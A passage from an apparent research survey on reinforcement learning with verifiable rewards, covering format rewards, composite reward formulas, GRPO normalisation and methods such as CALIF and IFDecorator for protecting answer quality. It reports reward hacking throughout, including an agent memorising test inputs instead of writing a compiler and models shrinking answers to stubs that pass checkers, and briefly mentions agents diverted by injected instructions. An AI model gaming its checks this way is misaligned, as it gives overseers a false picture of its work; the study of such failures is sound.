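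Task size may also matter, because a test suite that is adequate for a ten-line function can leave most of a large system unchecked. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming projects, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests for combinations of them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler. The agents revised their programs against the tests but received no further training, and some of the gap must come from ordinary bugs.

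### How much of the effect comes from evaluation

Sceptics argue that many reported effects of RLVR are partly due to how they were measured. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, accept that the method works but consider many headline gains unproven. They rescored published models under one standard procedure. Open-RS3, a small mathematics model, scored 30.9 on AIME 2024, compared with a reported 46.7. Of 14 published scores, 8 were higher than the standardised ones and 6 were lower. On a test with only 30 problems, the random seed and decoding settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

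Scores can also rise because a model answers more questions. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. A version trained only on examples showed almost the same change, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause.

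Test problems that a model has already seen are another source of error. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right final answer 58% of the time on MATH-500 and never on the newer AIME 2025.

These objections weaken the evidence for gains from format rewards more than the evidence for losses. Teaching a model to box its answers is like teaching it to attempt more questions, since both allow responses that would have scored nothing to score. The largest losses, such as the near-disappearance of genuine C++ repairs, are too large for these objections to explain. The twelve-point fall on AlpacaEval is weaker evidence, because small changes to a judge's set-up can shift scores by as much as many reported effects. The single GSM8K collapse is weaker evidence still.

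Tu and colleagues also give a reason to keep format rewards. Training on reasoning alone can make models worse at following instructions. So they recommend also rewarding format or instruction following, or at least testing instruction following separately.

### Where format checks stand

Ordered roughly by how much of the task they check, the rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | What it leaves unchecked | Result of training |
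|---|---|---|
| Matching a known final answer | The reasoning | Accuracy usually rose |
| About three unit tests per task | Behaviour on other inputs | Almost the same as with 105 tests |
| Correct labels for the given trains | Whether there is a rule | Real rule-finding levelled off |
| Compiling | Whether the program does its job | Genuine C++ repairs almost disappeared |
| Constraints on a text | Whether it answers the request | Judged quality fell |
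| A boxed or tagged answer | Whether the answer is right | Accuracy rose in several runs and collapsed in one |

Format checks are therefore an extreme case of a general problem. They check almost none of the content, and a model can often satisfy them before it gets any better at the task. In the mathematics runs, a reward for boxing the answer soon gave nearly every response the same score, whereas an answer key still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on every problem the model sometimes gets wrong.

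The last row shows that the result depends on more than coverage. Low coverage makes damage possible, but the damage also depends on whether an empty response is easier to produce than a full one that passes. Early saturation can limit the damage by removing the pressure to change, though responses still shrank in the run on IFTrain constraints.

No experiment has varied coverage across this whole range while holding the model, the prompts and the starting pass rate fixed. If content quality fell as far when the checker also tested most of what the user wanted, low coverage could not be the main cause. Zhang's result is some evidence against low coverage as the main cause, since 34 times as many tests made almost no difference. But even three unit tests require a program to do roughly the right thing, so that experiment compared two checkers that both had high coverage. Rewards that score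 content directly are harder for this explanation to account for, because models have learned to exploit rubric judges too.

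## Combining structural and semantic terms in one reward

A composite reward adds a content term to the format check. This does not always protect content, because some ways of combining the two terms still give a higher reward to poor answers in the right format than to good answers that sometimes break it.

### Sums, products and gates

Let $v$ be the format checker's result, 1 or 0, and $q$ the content score. A weighted sum, $w_f v + w_q q$, rewards format and content separately. A product, $v \times q$, rewards content only if the format passes. A gate makes one term conditional on the other, so either content counts only if the format passes ($w_f v + w_q v q$), or format counts only if the content is right ($w_q q + w_f v q$).

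Suppose a model can answer a problem with a safe guess or a careful attempt. The guess passes the format check 99% of the time and, when it passes, is right 30% of the time. The careful attempt is longer, with more room for formatting mistakes, so it passes only 50% of the time, but when it passes it is right 70% of the time. A program reads the answer from its tags, so a badly formatted answer gets no credit for content. With both weights set to 1, the summed reward averages $0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.30 \approx 1.29$ for the guess and $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.85$ for the careful attempt.

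| Reward | Safe guess | Careful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Content counts only if the format passes | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Format counts only if the answer is right | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Gating content on format makes no difference here, because a badly formatted answer already scores zero for content. Multiplying the two terms and gating format on content both favour the careful attempt, because neither gives any reward for a wrong answer.

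If the two weights add up to 1, the format weight must be below about 0.10 for the careful attempt to earn more than the guess, so even the 0.2 in *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* would be too high. Under the equal-weight sum, the careful attempt would earn more if it passed the format check more than 76% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest early in training, when a model may stop making careful attempts before it has learned to format them.

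A product also has a drawback, because a response that satisfies only one of the two terms gets no reward. If 5% of responses pass the format check and 30% of those are right, only 11% of groups of eight contain a response with a nonzero reward. With a sum, at least 34% do.

### A video model that stopped using its tools

*FrameThinker* describes a case much like the safe guess. The model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, starts with a sparse sample of frames from a video and can then request frames from a chosen interval, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. Its developers first fine-tuned it on 2,392 examples to teach it the syntax of these actions, then trained it with GRPO without a KL penalty.

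The format term that led this model to guess was about as large as the accuracy term. In an ablation comparing training with and without the format term, the number of actions dropped rapidly in the early stages when the term was included. The paper plots this decline but gives no accuracy figure for the run, so the ablation supports the claim about tool use but doesn't show how many correct answers were lost because of the format reward.

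The developers removed the format reward. A malformed action still ended the attempt with no accuracy reward, so the remaining reward worked like the product of a format term and an accuracy term. To encourage tool use, they tried a bonus for every action, but the model began repeating one simple action while its reasoning turned into meaningless text. They then gave the bonus only when the final answer was right, which stopped the collapse.

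The model still sometimes reasoned about one part of the video and requested frames from another, and earned the bonus if its answer happened to be right. The final reward therefore multiplies the total by a consistency check:

$$R = (R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{action}}) \times V$$

where $V$ is 1 if the actions match the reasoning and 0 otherwise. A gate does not make every term safe, however. When the developers paid for each additional turn, training collapsed even if the payment depended on a correct answer.

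With the final reward, accuracy on the Video-Holmes benchmark reached 56.1%, compared with 27.8% for the original model. The benchmark uses the same measure as the accuracy reward, but on test questions with known answers, so better formatting alone could not raise the score. The comparison covers the whole method, including the new tools and the fine-tuning, so how much of the gain came from the reward design is unknown.

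### Why a weighted sum worked on GSM8K

The GSM8K project whose format-only run collapsed also tried a weighted sum of the two rewards, with 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5% and format compliance from 39.0% to 83.8%. The experimenter had expected the easier format reward to crowd out the accuracy reward.

Format compliance improved first, reaching 64.5% by step 20, while accuracy slipped to 22.3% before recovering. A run that rewarded accuracy alone ended at 33.5% accuracy, only one point higher than the combined run, but its format compliance fell to 6.2%. Adding the format reward therefore reduced accuracy only slightly and kept the model using the tags.

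The weights may explain why this sum did not lead to the same collapse. At the end of the format-only run, the model tagged every answer and was right 2.5% of the time. Under the combined reward, that behaviour would earn about $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.025 \approx 0.32$, less than the 0.38 the untrained model already earned. With equal weights, the collapsed behaviour would earn 0.51 and the untrained model would still earn 0.38, so collapse would raise the reward. The untrained model earns more only if the format weight is below about 0.37. This estimate is rough because the 2.5% comes from a stricter way of reading answers than the reward used.

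That difference also makes the accuracy figures partly independent of the reward. The reward accepted the right number anywhere in the response, while the reported accuracy checked only the last number, although both used the same answer key. The result comes from one run, and 4.5 of the 6.7 points of improvement appeared between the last two evaluations, so it is stronger evidence that accuracy did not collapse than that it improved.

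### Which term drives the update

Weights do not fully determine how much each term matters in GRPO. Under a weighted sum, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{w_f(v_i - \bar v) + w_q(q_i - \bar q)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $\bar v$ and $\bar q$ are the group's averages. If nearly all responses in a group have the same format score, the first bracket is close to zero for most of them, whatever the weight. The term that varies more within the group, after weighting, has more influence on which responses training reinforces.

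*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) writes out the variance of a two-term reward:

$$\text{Var}(R) = w_f^2\,\text{Var}(v) + w_q^2\,\text{Var}(q) + 2 w_f w_q\,\text{Cov}(v, q)$$

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right and correctness is unrelated to format, so that the covariance is zero. The content term then has a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ before weighting. Format accounts for the following shares of the total variance:

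| Responses with the right format | Equal weights | Format weight half the content weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 57% |
| 90% | 65% | 32% |
| 99% | 17% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

On a hard task, the format reward can therefore dominate training until nearly every response follows the format. *MO-GRPO* (2025) concludes that GRPO's bias towards high-variance rewards makes it prone to reward hacking, and proposes rescaling each reward according to its variance.

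A wider range for the correctness reward can instead give content more weight than format. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward that ran from −3 to 3.

| Training method | Tool-call accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
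| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model improved at choosing tools but never learned the format, probably because the division enlarges the advantages in groups where only format varies. Without it, the correctness reward, which has a wider range, outweighs them. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. These scores are averages over five runs on a separate benchmark, so they do not just repeat the training reward.

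Adding the rewards before normalising also discards information. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA give the example of two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first response passes both checks and the second passes neither, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the first response passes only one check.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, examine the denominator of the advantage formula. In their example with three rewards, one has such a large scale that its variance makes up 91% of the total. Their method gives each reward that varies the same influence on the denominator and keeps the weights in the numerator unchanged. This cannot change which responses in a group rank highest, but it changes how strongly each group affects the model.

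They tested it with a coding reward in which format, syntax and compilation carried 10% of the total weight. With GRPO, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that ran without errors rose from 80.7% to 85.5%, but the share that passed every test rose only from 14.9% to 15.8%. With the new denominator, the share that ran without errors stayed at 80.7% and the share that passed every test reached 24.1%. The largest term in the reward also came from the tests, but the evaluation used new problems.

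### Changing the weights, and gating instead

If one term is much easier than the other, a model may satisfy it first even when the weights are equal. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found this in a mathematics experiment that rewarded correct answers and, as a format check, responses of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

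Reducing the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how often a 7-billion-parameter version broke the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. Gating had a larger effect. The researchers paid the length reward only for correct answers, with these results on AIME, the hardest of their five tests:

| Reward and method | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
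| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate recovered accuracy but led to more long responses. With GRPO, accuracy rose only on AIME and stayed the same or fell by about a point on the other four tests. With GDPO, accuracy rose on three of the five tests and fell slightly on one. All these scores come from checking answers against a key on problems outside the training set, so response length is not part of the accuracy measure, although a model that stops early may get fewer answers right.

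### Syntax before content in JSON recipes

*RL-Struct* (December 2025) combines five reward terms in a weighted sum. It trained Qwen3-4B for 250 steps to write recipes as JSON objects with ingredients, steps and nutritional information.

| Term | What the program checks | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The text parses as JSON | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Structure | Every required key appears | 1.0 | 1.0 |
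| Format | A Markdown code block (0.5) and a JSON label (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Correctness | Word overlap with a reference recipe, measured by F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length | A penalty of 0.1 outside a set range | 0.1 | 0 |

Under this summed reward, a recipe with perfect form and entirely wrong values would earn 2.4 of the 2.9 available points, or 83%. Even so, the model scored 84.5 on the paper's content measure after this training, compared with 80.0 for a version trained only on examples.

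The ablation removes one structural term at a time:

| Reward | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Without validity | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Without structure | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| Without format | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

Each structural term mostly improved the property it checked, and removing any of them changed the content score by at most 1.5 points. But every run included the correctness term, so the table cannot show whether that term protected content.

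Another comparison suggests that training on format alone may account for part of the gain. The researchers also trained a model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred recipe was valid JSON and the rejected one had a syntax error or missing keys. The preferred recipes were not chosen for their content, yet the model's content score was 82.0, two points above that of the model trained only on examples. DPO and training with the combined reward differ in too many ways to attribute the remaining 2.5 points to the correctness term.

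The content score is only partly independent of the reward. Word overlap, which the reward also used, makes up 40% of the score, and a rating by GPT-4-Turbo, which was not used in training, makes up the other 60%. The paper reports only the combined score, so a rise of about 11 points in overlap could in principle explain the whole 4.5-point gain, with no change in GPT-4-Turbo's ratings.

The paper also reports that validity rose quickly during the first 100 steps, while correctness improved more gradually over the next 150. The researchers suggest that the heavier structural weights make the structural part of the gradient dominate at first, but they did not measure gradients. Heavier weights are probably not necessary for structure to improve first, since the length reward in the GDPO experiment also improved first with equal weights. JSON validity is easy to learn and varies a lot between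 early responses, so it strongly influences training at the start and has little influence once most responses parse.

In a manual check of failures, most of the reward-trained model's errors were wrong values in valid JSON or minor formatting mistakes, while the model trained on examples mostly invented keys or left brackets open. Learning syntax first did not visibly harm the content, perhaps because the model was already filling in plausible recipes partway through training.

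### A multiplier for schema violations

Apple's *SO-Bench*, on extracting information from images into JSON, uses a reward close to a product. Text that is not valid JSON gets −0.1. Any other output gets

$$R = \alpha \times m^2$$

where $m$ is the share of reference fields that the output matches. The multiplier $\alpha$ is 1.0 if the output follows the schema and 0.8 if it does not. An output that follows the schema but gets every field wrong earns nothing, so an empty object has almost no appeal.

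With the multiplier, an output that matches every field but violates the schema earns 0.8, slightly less than the $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for a compliant output that matches 90% of the fields. The model should therefore accept losing up to about a tenth of its correct fields to follow the schema. Squaring $m$ makes each additional match worth more as the output improves. Going from 40% to 50% of fields adds 0.09, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

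Even with this reward, structure improved far more than content. Reinforcement learning on 14,000 examples raised a 3-billion-parameter model's schema validity from 58.7% to 72.0%, but its field matches only from 45.6% to 47.1%. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples raised schema validity to 81.3% and field matches to 54.9%. Multiplying the two reward terms can remove the incentive to write empty answers, but it cannot add knowledge that the model's own responses lack. The researchers suspect that the small model learned less from its own outputs than from the stronger models' answers in the fine-tuning data.

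The content measure was not independent of the reward, because both count matched fields. The content measure also ignores extra fields, so a model could invent them without lowering its score unless the schema forbids them. A reward that ignores extra fields might encourage a model to add them, and the evaluation would not detect them either.

### When only the judge's score still varies

After the format term saturates, only the content term distinguishes the responses. This is useful if that term is accurate, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works through a case in which seven of eight responses have the same reward and one has a slightly higher reward. The higher one gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the difference. If a judge gives seven answers 0.80 and one 0.81, the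 advantages are the same as if one answer were right and the other seven wrong.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that removing the division improves results when rewards are finely graded and noisy, but has little effect on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. The tool-calling experiment shows that removing the division is risky while the model still has to learn the format. Even after the format term has saturated, it can again account for most of the variance if one response in a group breaks the format while the judge's scores are nearly equal.

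Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, used a judge because a reward for correct decisions had not preserved the reasoning. Their models at Meta read a post and a policy, write an explanation and decide whether the post breaks the policy. Under that reward, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors also fell, but largely because the shorter explanations contained fewer claims.

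The researchers write that "structural stability and semantic grounding do not naturally co-evolve". Models trained with reinforcement learning without first learning from examples increasingly departed from their instructions. Models first fine-tuned on examples kept a coherent structure but more often invented facts to support their decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both kinds of error, and a separate model for detecting invented claims also checked the facts, so these measurements did not come from the reward. They do not show that a format reward caused the problem, because reinforcement learning mainly rewarded the final decision and the stable structure came from the earlier fine-tuning.

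The team's final reward gives equal weight to accuracy, format, length and a rubric score for the reasoning. On one task, the F1 of the decisions changed as follows:

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adding length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Adding length and the rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

F1 measures the decisions against known labels, so it does not depend on the rubric judge. Scoring the reasoning therefore seems to have helped the decisions too, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. The table does not show whether the explanations became more factual.

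*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) trains small models to diagnose when an AI agent has strayed from its task, for example after reading a malicious instruction in an email, and to decide whether to roll the agent back or alert a person. The reward combines eight structural terms, which cover tags, length, valid JSON, required keys and permitted values, with one semantic term. For the semantic term, a 14-billion-parameter judge model, instructed to ignore formatting, scores whether the diagnosis fits the evidence.

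The judge's score rose from 0.71 to 0.90 for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model and from 0.47 to 0.66 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same judge supplied the reward, so these gains are not independent evidence. The judge's reward also conflicted with a structural term. Granite's score for keeping its output short fell from 0.14 to 0.08, apparently because the judge gave higher scores to fuller reasoning.

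An independent test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. A GPT-4o agent completed 35.3% of its tasks when nothing diverted it, and none when injected instructions diverted it and it had no help. With the untrained Granite model as its diagnostician, the diverted agent still completed none, but with the trained model it completed 27.5%. Task completion is much harder to fake than a judge's score. But the recovery system needs output in an exact schema, so learning the format alone could account for part of the improvement, and there was no training run without the judge to separate that effect from the judge's.

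## Methods for protecting content quality, and how they fail

Researchers have tried several ways to keep training on constraint checkers from making a model's answers less substantive. Some limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, and others add a measure of content quality to the reward. Most protect the content but lose much of the gain in compliance with the constraints.

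### A stronger KL penalty

Raising $\beta$ is the simplest method, because it needs no new signal about content. In Yoon and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-1.7B, a $\beta$ of 0.05 kept answer quality at its original level, but compliance rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 19.2 at the usual $\beta$ of 0.001.

The KL penalty has such a large downside because it applies to every change in what the model writes. Replacing an explanation with one word raises the KL divergence, but so does keeping the explanation and adding the required emoji.

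A milder penalty does not reliably help either. When Guo and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.005 to a method that already checked content, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 83.7 to 82.6, and its average over 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.2 to 65.9.

### A bonus from a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues combined the constraint checkers with a reward model trained on general preferences. Let $V$ be the points a response earns for its constraints and $S$ the reward model's score. The final reward is

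$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one constraint worth one point, a good compliant answer earns 2, a poor compliant one earns 0.5 and a non-compliant one earns 0. A compliant stub therefore still earns more than an excellent answer that breaks the constraint. If a prompt has several constraints worth one point each, passing the threshold is worth as much as meeting one and a half constraints. An answer that meets four of five constraints and scores above 7 earns 5, while one that meets all five but scores lower earns 4.5.

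| Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus prevented 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only 45% of the gain on IFEval and 24% of the gain on IFBench. A shorter run may explain some of the lost compliance. The model with the bonus trained for 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt, whereas the team's runs that trained on constraints alone typically used about 2,000 steps and 16 responses.

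A fixed threshold can also fail on difficult prompts. If every compliant answer in a group scores below 7, each loses the same 0.5 points, so the reward model doesn't affect which of them training favours. This is most likely with awkward constraints, where stubs are also most common.

### Checking intent and setting traps

IFDecorator, the method by Guo and colleagues, gives no reward at all to a response that misses the point of the instruction. The reward is a logical AND:

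$$R = V_{\text{intent}} \wedge V_{\text{scripts}} \wedge V_{\text{criteria}}$$

Scripts check format and length, and a language model checks criteria such as style and coherence. For intent, a judge (normally Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) infers what the user wants and checks whether the response provides it. A copied placeholder passes the script but should fail the intent check and earn 0, as would a response in the wrong format.

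The method also filters its training instructions by difficulty. A second model attempts each instruction several times, and the method keeps the instruction only if the pass rate falls within a set range. This removes contradictory and very easy constraints. It may also reduce the pressure towards stubs, since the constraints that models rarely met did the most harm in Yoon and colleagues' runs. Guo and colleagues did not test this directly. Without the filter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score was 4.6 points lower, but they do not give a hacking rate for that run.

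They measure hacking with the trap instructions described earlier. Let $T$ be the set of traps, and let $h(I)$ be 1 if the model's response to trap $I$ matches at least one known trick and 0 otherwise. The hack rate is

$$\text{MHR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{I \in T} h(I)$$

According to the paper, the intent check lowered this rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The drop would look much larger if measured from 65.7%, but that figure was the peak in a run that used scripts alone. The rate covers only tricks that someone has already listed. A detector for copied placeholders, dummy lists, repetition and bare section markers would miss the reply "config" to a request to explain some code. The traps stay out of the reward because a model could otherwise learn to avoid the listed tricks and find others.

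The check reduced compliance on IFEval only slightly. The best model trained with it scored 87.4%, compared with 90.0% for a version without it. But IFEval's constraints are relatively easy and similar to those in training, so the reduction could be larger on unfamiliar constraints.

The judge's ability mattered too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on general benchmarks fell by 2.3 points when it was trained with a judge of its own size, but rose by 0.2 with the 32B judge. The smaller judge still reduced hacking substantially, so it seems to have detected the obvious tricks but given worse feedback on everything else.

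### Content requirements inside the reward

Goldstein and colleagues made content part of the instructions themselves. Each prompt in their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for a document on a topic, usually with an outline and requirements for individual sections. A section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships might have to describe the first tournament, use German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check the language and the word count, while Gemma-4-31B judges whether the section covers the required history. The reward is

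$$R = 0.1 \times \text{structure} + 0.9 \times \text{body}$$

where "structure" is the share of outline requirements that the document meets and "body" is the share of all other requirements.

The body score, which has a weight of 0.9, includes word counts and language checks as well as content. Suppose each section has two requirements for a program to check and two for the judge. A document with the right headings and one empty sentence per section, in the right language and with the right keywords, could earn $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. The formula therefore does not guarantee the near-zero score that Goldstein and colleagues say such a document would get, but it does ensure that a full document can earn much more than a stub.

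Training on LIFT-Train did not make responses collapse. The median response from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, compared with 18 words at the end of the run on IFTrain constraints. However, the model learned almost nothing about unfamiliar constraints:

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
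| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |

LIFT-Bench uses the same scoring formula, judge and kind of prompt as the training, so the 40-point gain on it is not independent evidence. The gains on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are under one point. They suggest that LIFT-Train did no harm, but are too small to show an improvement.

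LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in its prompts as well as its reward. Responses also stayed long in the control run mentioned earlier, which used flat prompts that have no outline and, like IFTrain's, state the constraints in ordinary sentences. But the flat prompts still ask for documents on encyclopedia topics, while IFTrain attaches constraints to all kinds of user requests, including questions with short answers. A model may be more likely to shrink a mathematics answer to one word than to do the same to a document. Training on the LIFT-Train prompts without the judged requirements would separate the effect of the reward from that of the task.

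### CALIF and its likelihood range

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) rewards answers that would be plausible if the user had made the same request without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues designed it to supply this plausibility term, which Bayes' rule requires and the format checker leaves out.

Before training, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraint and one without it. The method then computes the average log-probability per token of both responses given the request alone. Call the results $\ell_0$ for the response written with the constraint and $\ell_1$ for the one written without it. During training, a new response whose log-probability is $\ell$ earns

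$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the share of constraints met and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $\ell_0$ happens to be larger than $\ell_1$, no response gets the bonus, and any response above $\ell_1$ earns 0.

Suppose the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe in at most 150 words, with $\ell_0 = -1.6$ and $\ell_1 = -1.1$. A short recipe with a log-probability of −1.4 earns a reward of 1.1. The single word "Dessert", at −5, earns 1.0. A response that repeats one phrase up to the word limit might have a log-probability of −0.5 and earn 0 because it is more predictable than an ordinary answer.

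Early in training, the bonus is almost too small to discourage stubs. If a group of eight contains two short recipes, two stubs and four responses over the limit, GRPO gives the recipes an advantage of +1.09, the stubs +0.90 and the long responses −1.00. Training then reinforces stubs almost as strongly as recipes. Once all eight responses are within the limit, their rewards differ only in the bonus. With four recipes and four stubs, the advantages become +1 and −1, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This may explain why CALIF preserved quality at every $\alpha$ that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.0, although larger values reduced the gain in compliance.

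Across five model configurations, CALIF raised average compliance on IFBench from 27.0% to 34.6% and average quality from 4.51 to 4.59. Its compliance gain was 43% of the gain from the unmodified constraint reward, which lowered quality to 2.96. When a response went from failing to passing, quality fell by an average of 0.28 points under CALIF and 2.05 under the unmodified reward.

CALIF also raised 40 of the 45 scores on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. Three of the five declines were in usefulness, but none of those three exceeded one point.

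### Why CALIF needs both bounds

Yoon and colleagues tested each part of the reward on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Compliance | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Direct bonus for likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

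Without the lower bound, the stub "Dessert" would get the same bonus as the recipe. Removing that bound left compliance and quality about the same as with no content term, and responses became even shorter. Without the upper bound, responses grew longer and more predictable, and quality fell by about half a point.

The upper bound may also reduce compliance. If a constraint is so easy that it hardly changes the answer, then at the start of training a new response and the one that set $\ell_1$ are samples from nearly the same distribution. The new response has about a 50% chance of being the more likely of the two, so roughly half of all good compliant answers would get no reward. In one test, Yoon and colleagues set the bounds from eight responses of each kind and widened the range slightly. Compliance rose to 30.7% and quality stayed at 4.00, which fits this explanation, although the increase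 is small.

CALIF adds little compute, because it reuses the frozen reference policy and needs at most one extra pass through that model for each response. It also worked with $\beta$ set to zero, so it does not depend on a KL penalty. But it measures responses against the reference policy's own writing, so if that model answers a type of request badly, CALIF does little to improve those answers.

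### Likelihood or a judge

Yoon and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could protect quality. They gave the same bonus $\alpha$ to any response that met at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. The original model was the judge in one version, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge in the other.

| Starting model | Content signal | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |
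| Tulu 3 8B | Judged by the original model | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Judged by Qwen3-30B | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Judged by the original model | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Judged by Qwen3-30B | 41.0 | 5.32 |

CALIF gave higher compliance than the judges in all four comparisons, but lower quality in three. The quality scores are biased towards the judges because the evaluation used the same instructions as the judges' rewards. The rubric scores use different instructions, and CALIF beat both judges on all nine of them for Tulu 3 and on six for Qwen3-4B. The stronger judge did better than CALIF on both of Qwen3-4B's AdvancedIF scores, so likelihood is not always the better signal.

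### References, rubrics and separate stages

A content signal can also come from a reference answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini list the key points of each reference answer and the keywords that express them. Their content reward compares the keywords in the response with those in the reference:

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)}$$

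For key point $m$, $K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the response. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both. If the reference mentions mascarpone, espresso and cocoa, a response that repeats each word three times scores 3/9. A response that just lists the three words in order would get full marks, but the model has to produce them without seeing the reference. The other half of the reward comes from small programs that compare the response's features, such as length and Markdown, with those of the reference.

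This reward, called RLVRR, raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's average on five instruction-following benchmarks from 9.6 to 31.1. With only the half of the reward that checks form, the model still reached 18.1. A format-only reward again improved a model, in this case one that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Starting from the instruction-tuned version, the full reward raised AlpacaEval from 17.0 to 24.3 and IFEval from 54.9 to 61.3. Both scores rose without a tradeoff, but the training prompts were ordinary requests that lacked the awkward constraints that cause tradeoffs.

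Rubrics do not need a reference answer. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) trained one model to write a list of criteria for each prompt and another to check responses against them. It fine-tuned the checker on human verdicts and added criteria to discourage reward hacking. The method raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark by 6.7 points. That benchmark also scores responses against rubrics, so the gain shows that the model learned to satisfy such criteria, including ones written by people, but not whether quality changed in ways the rubrics leave out.

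Another approach is to train on content and checkable constraints separately. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, first trained models to prefer responses that respect subjective constraints, such as an encouraging tone. For each prompt, the model learned to favour one good response over three flawed ones:

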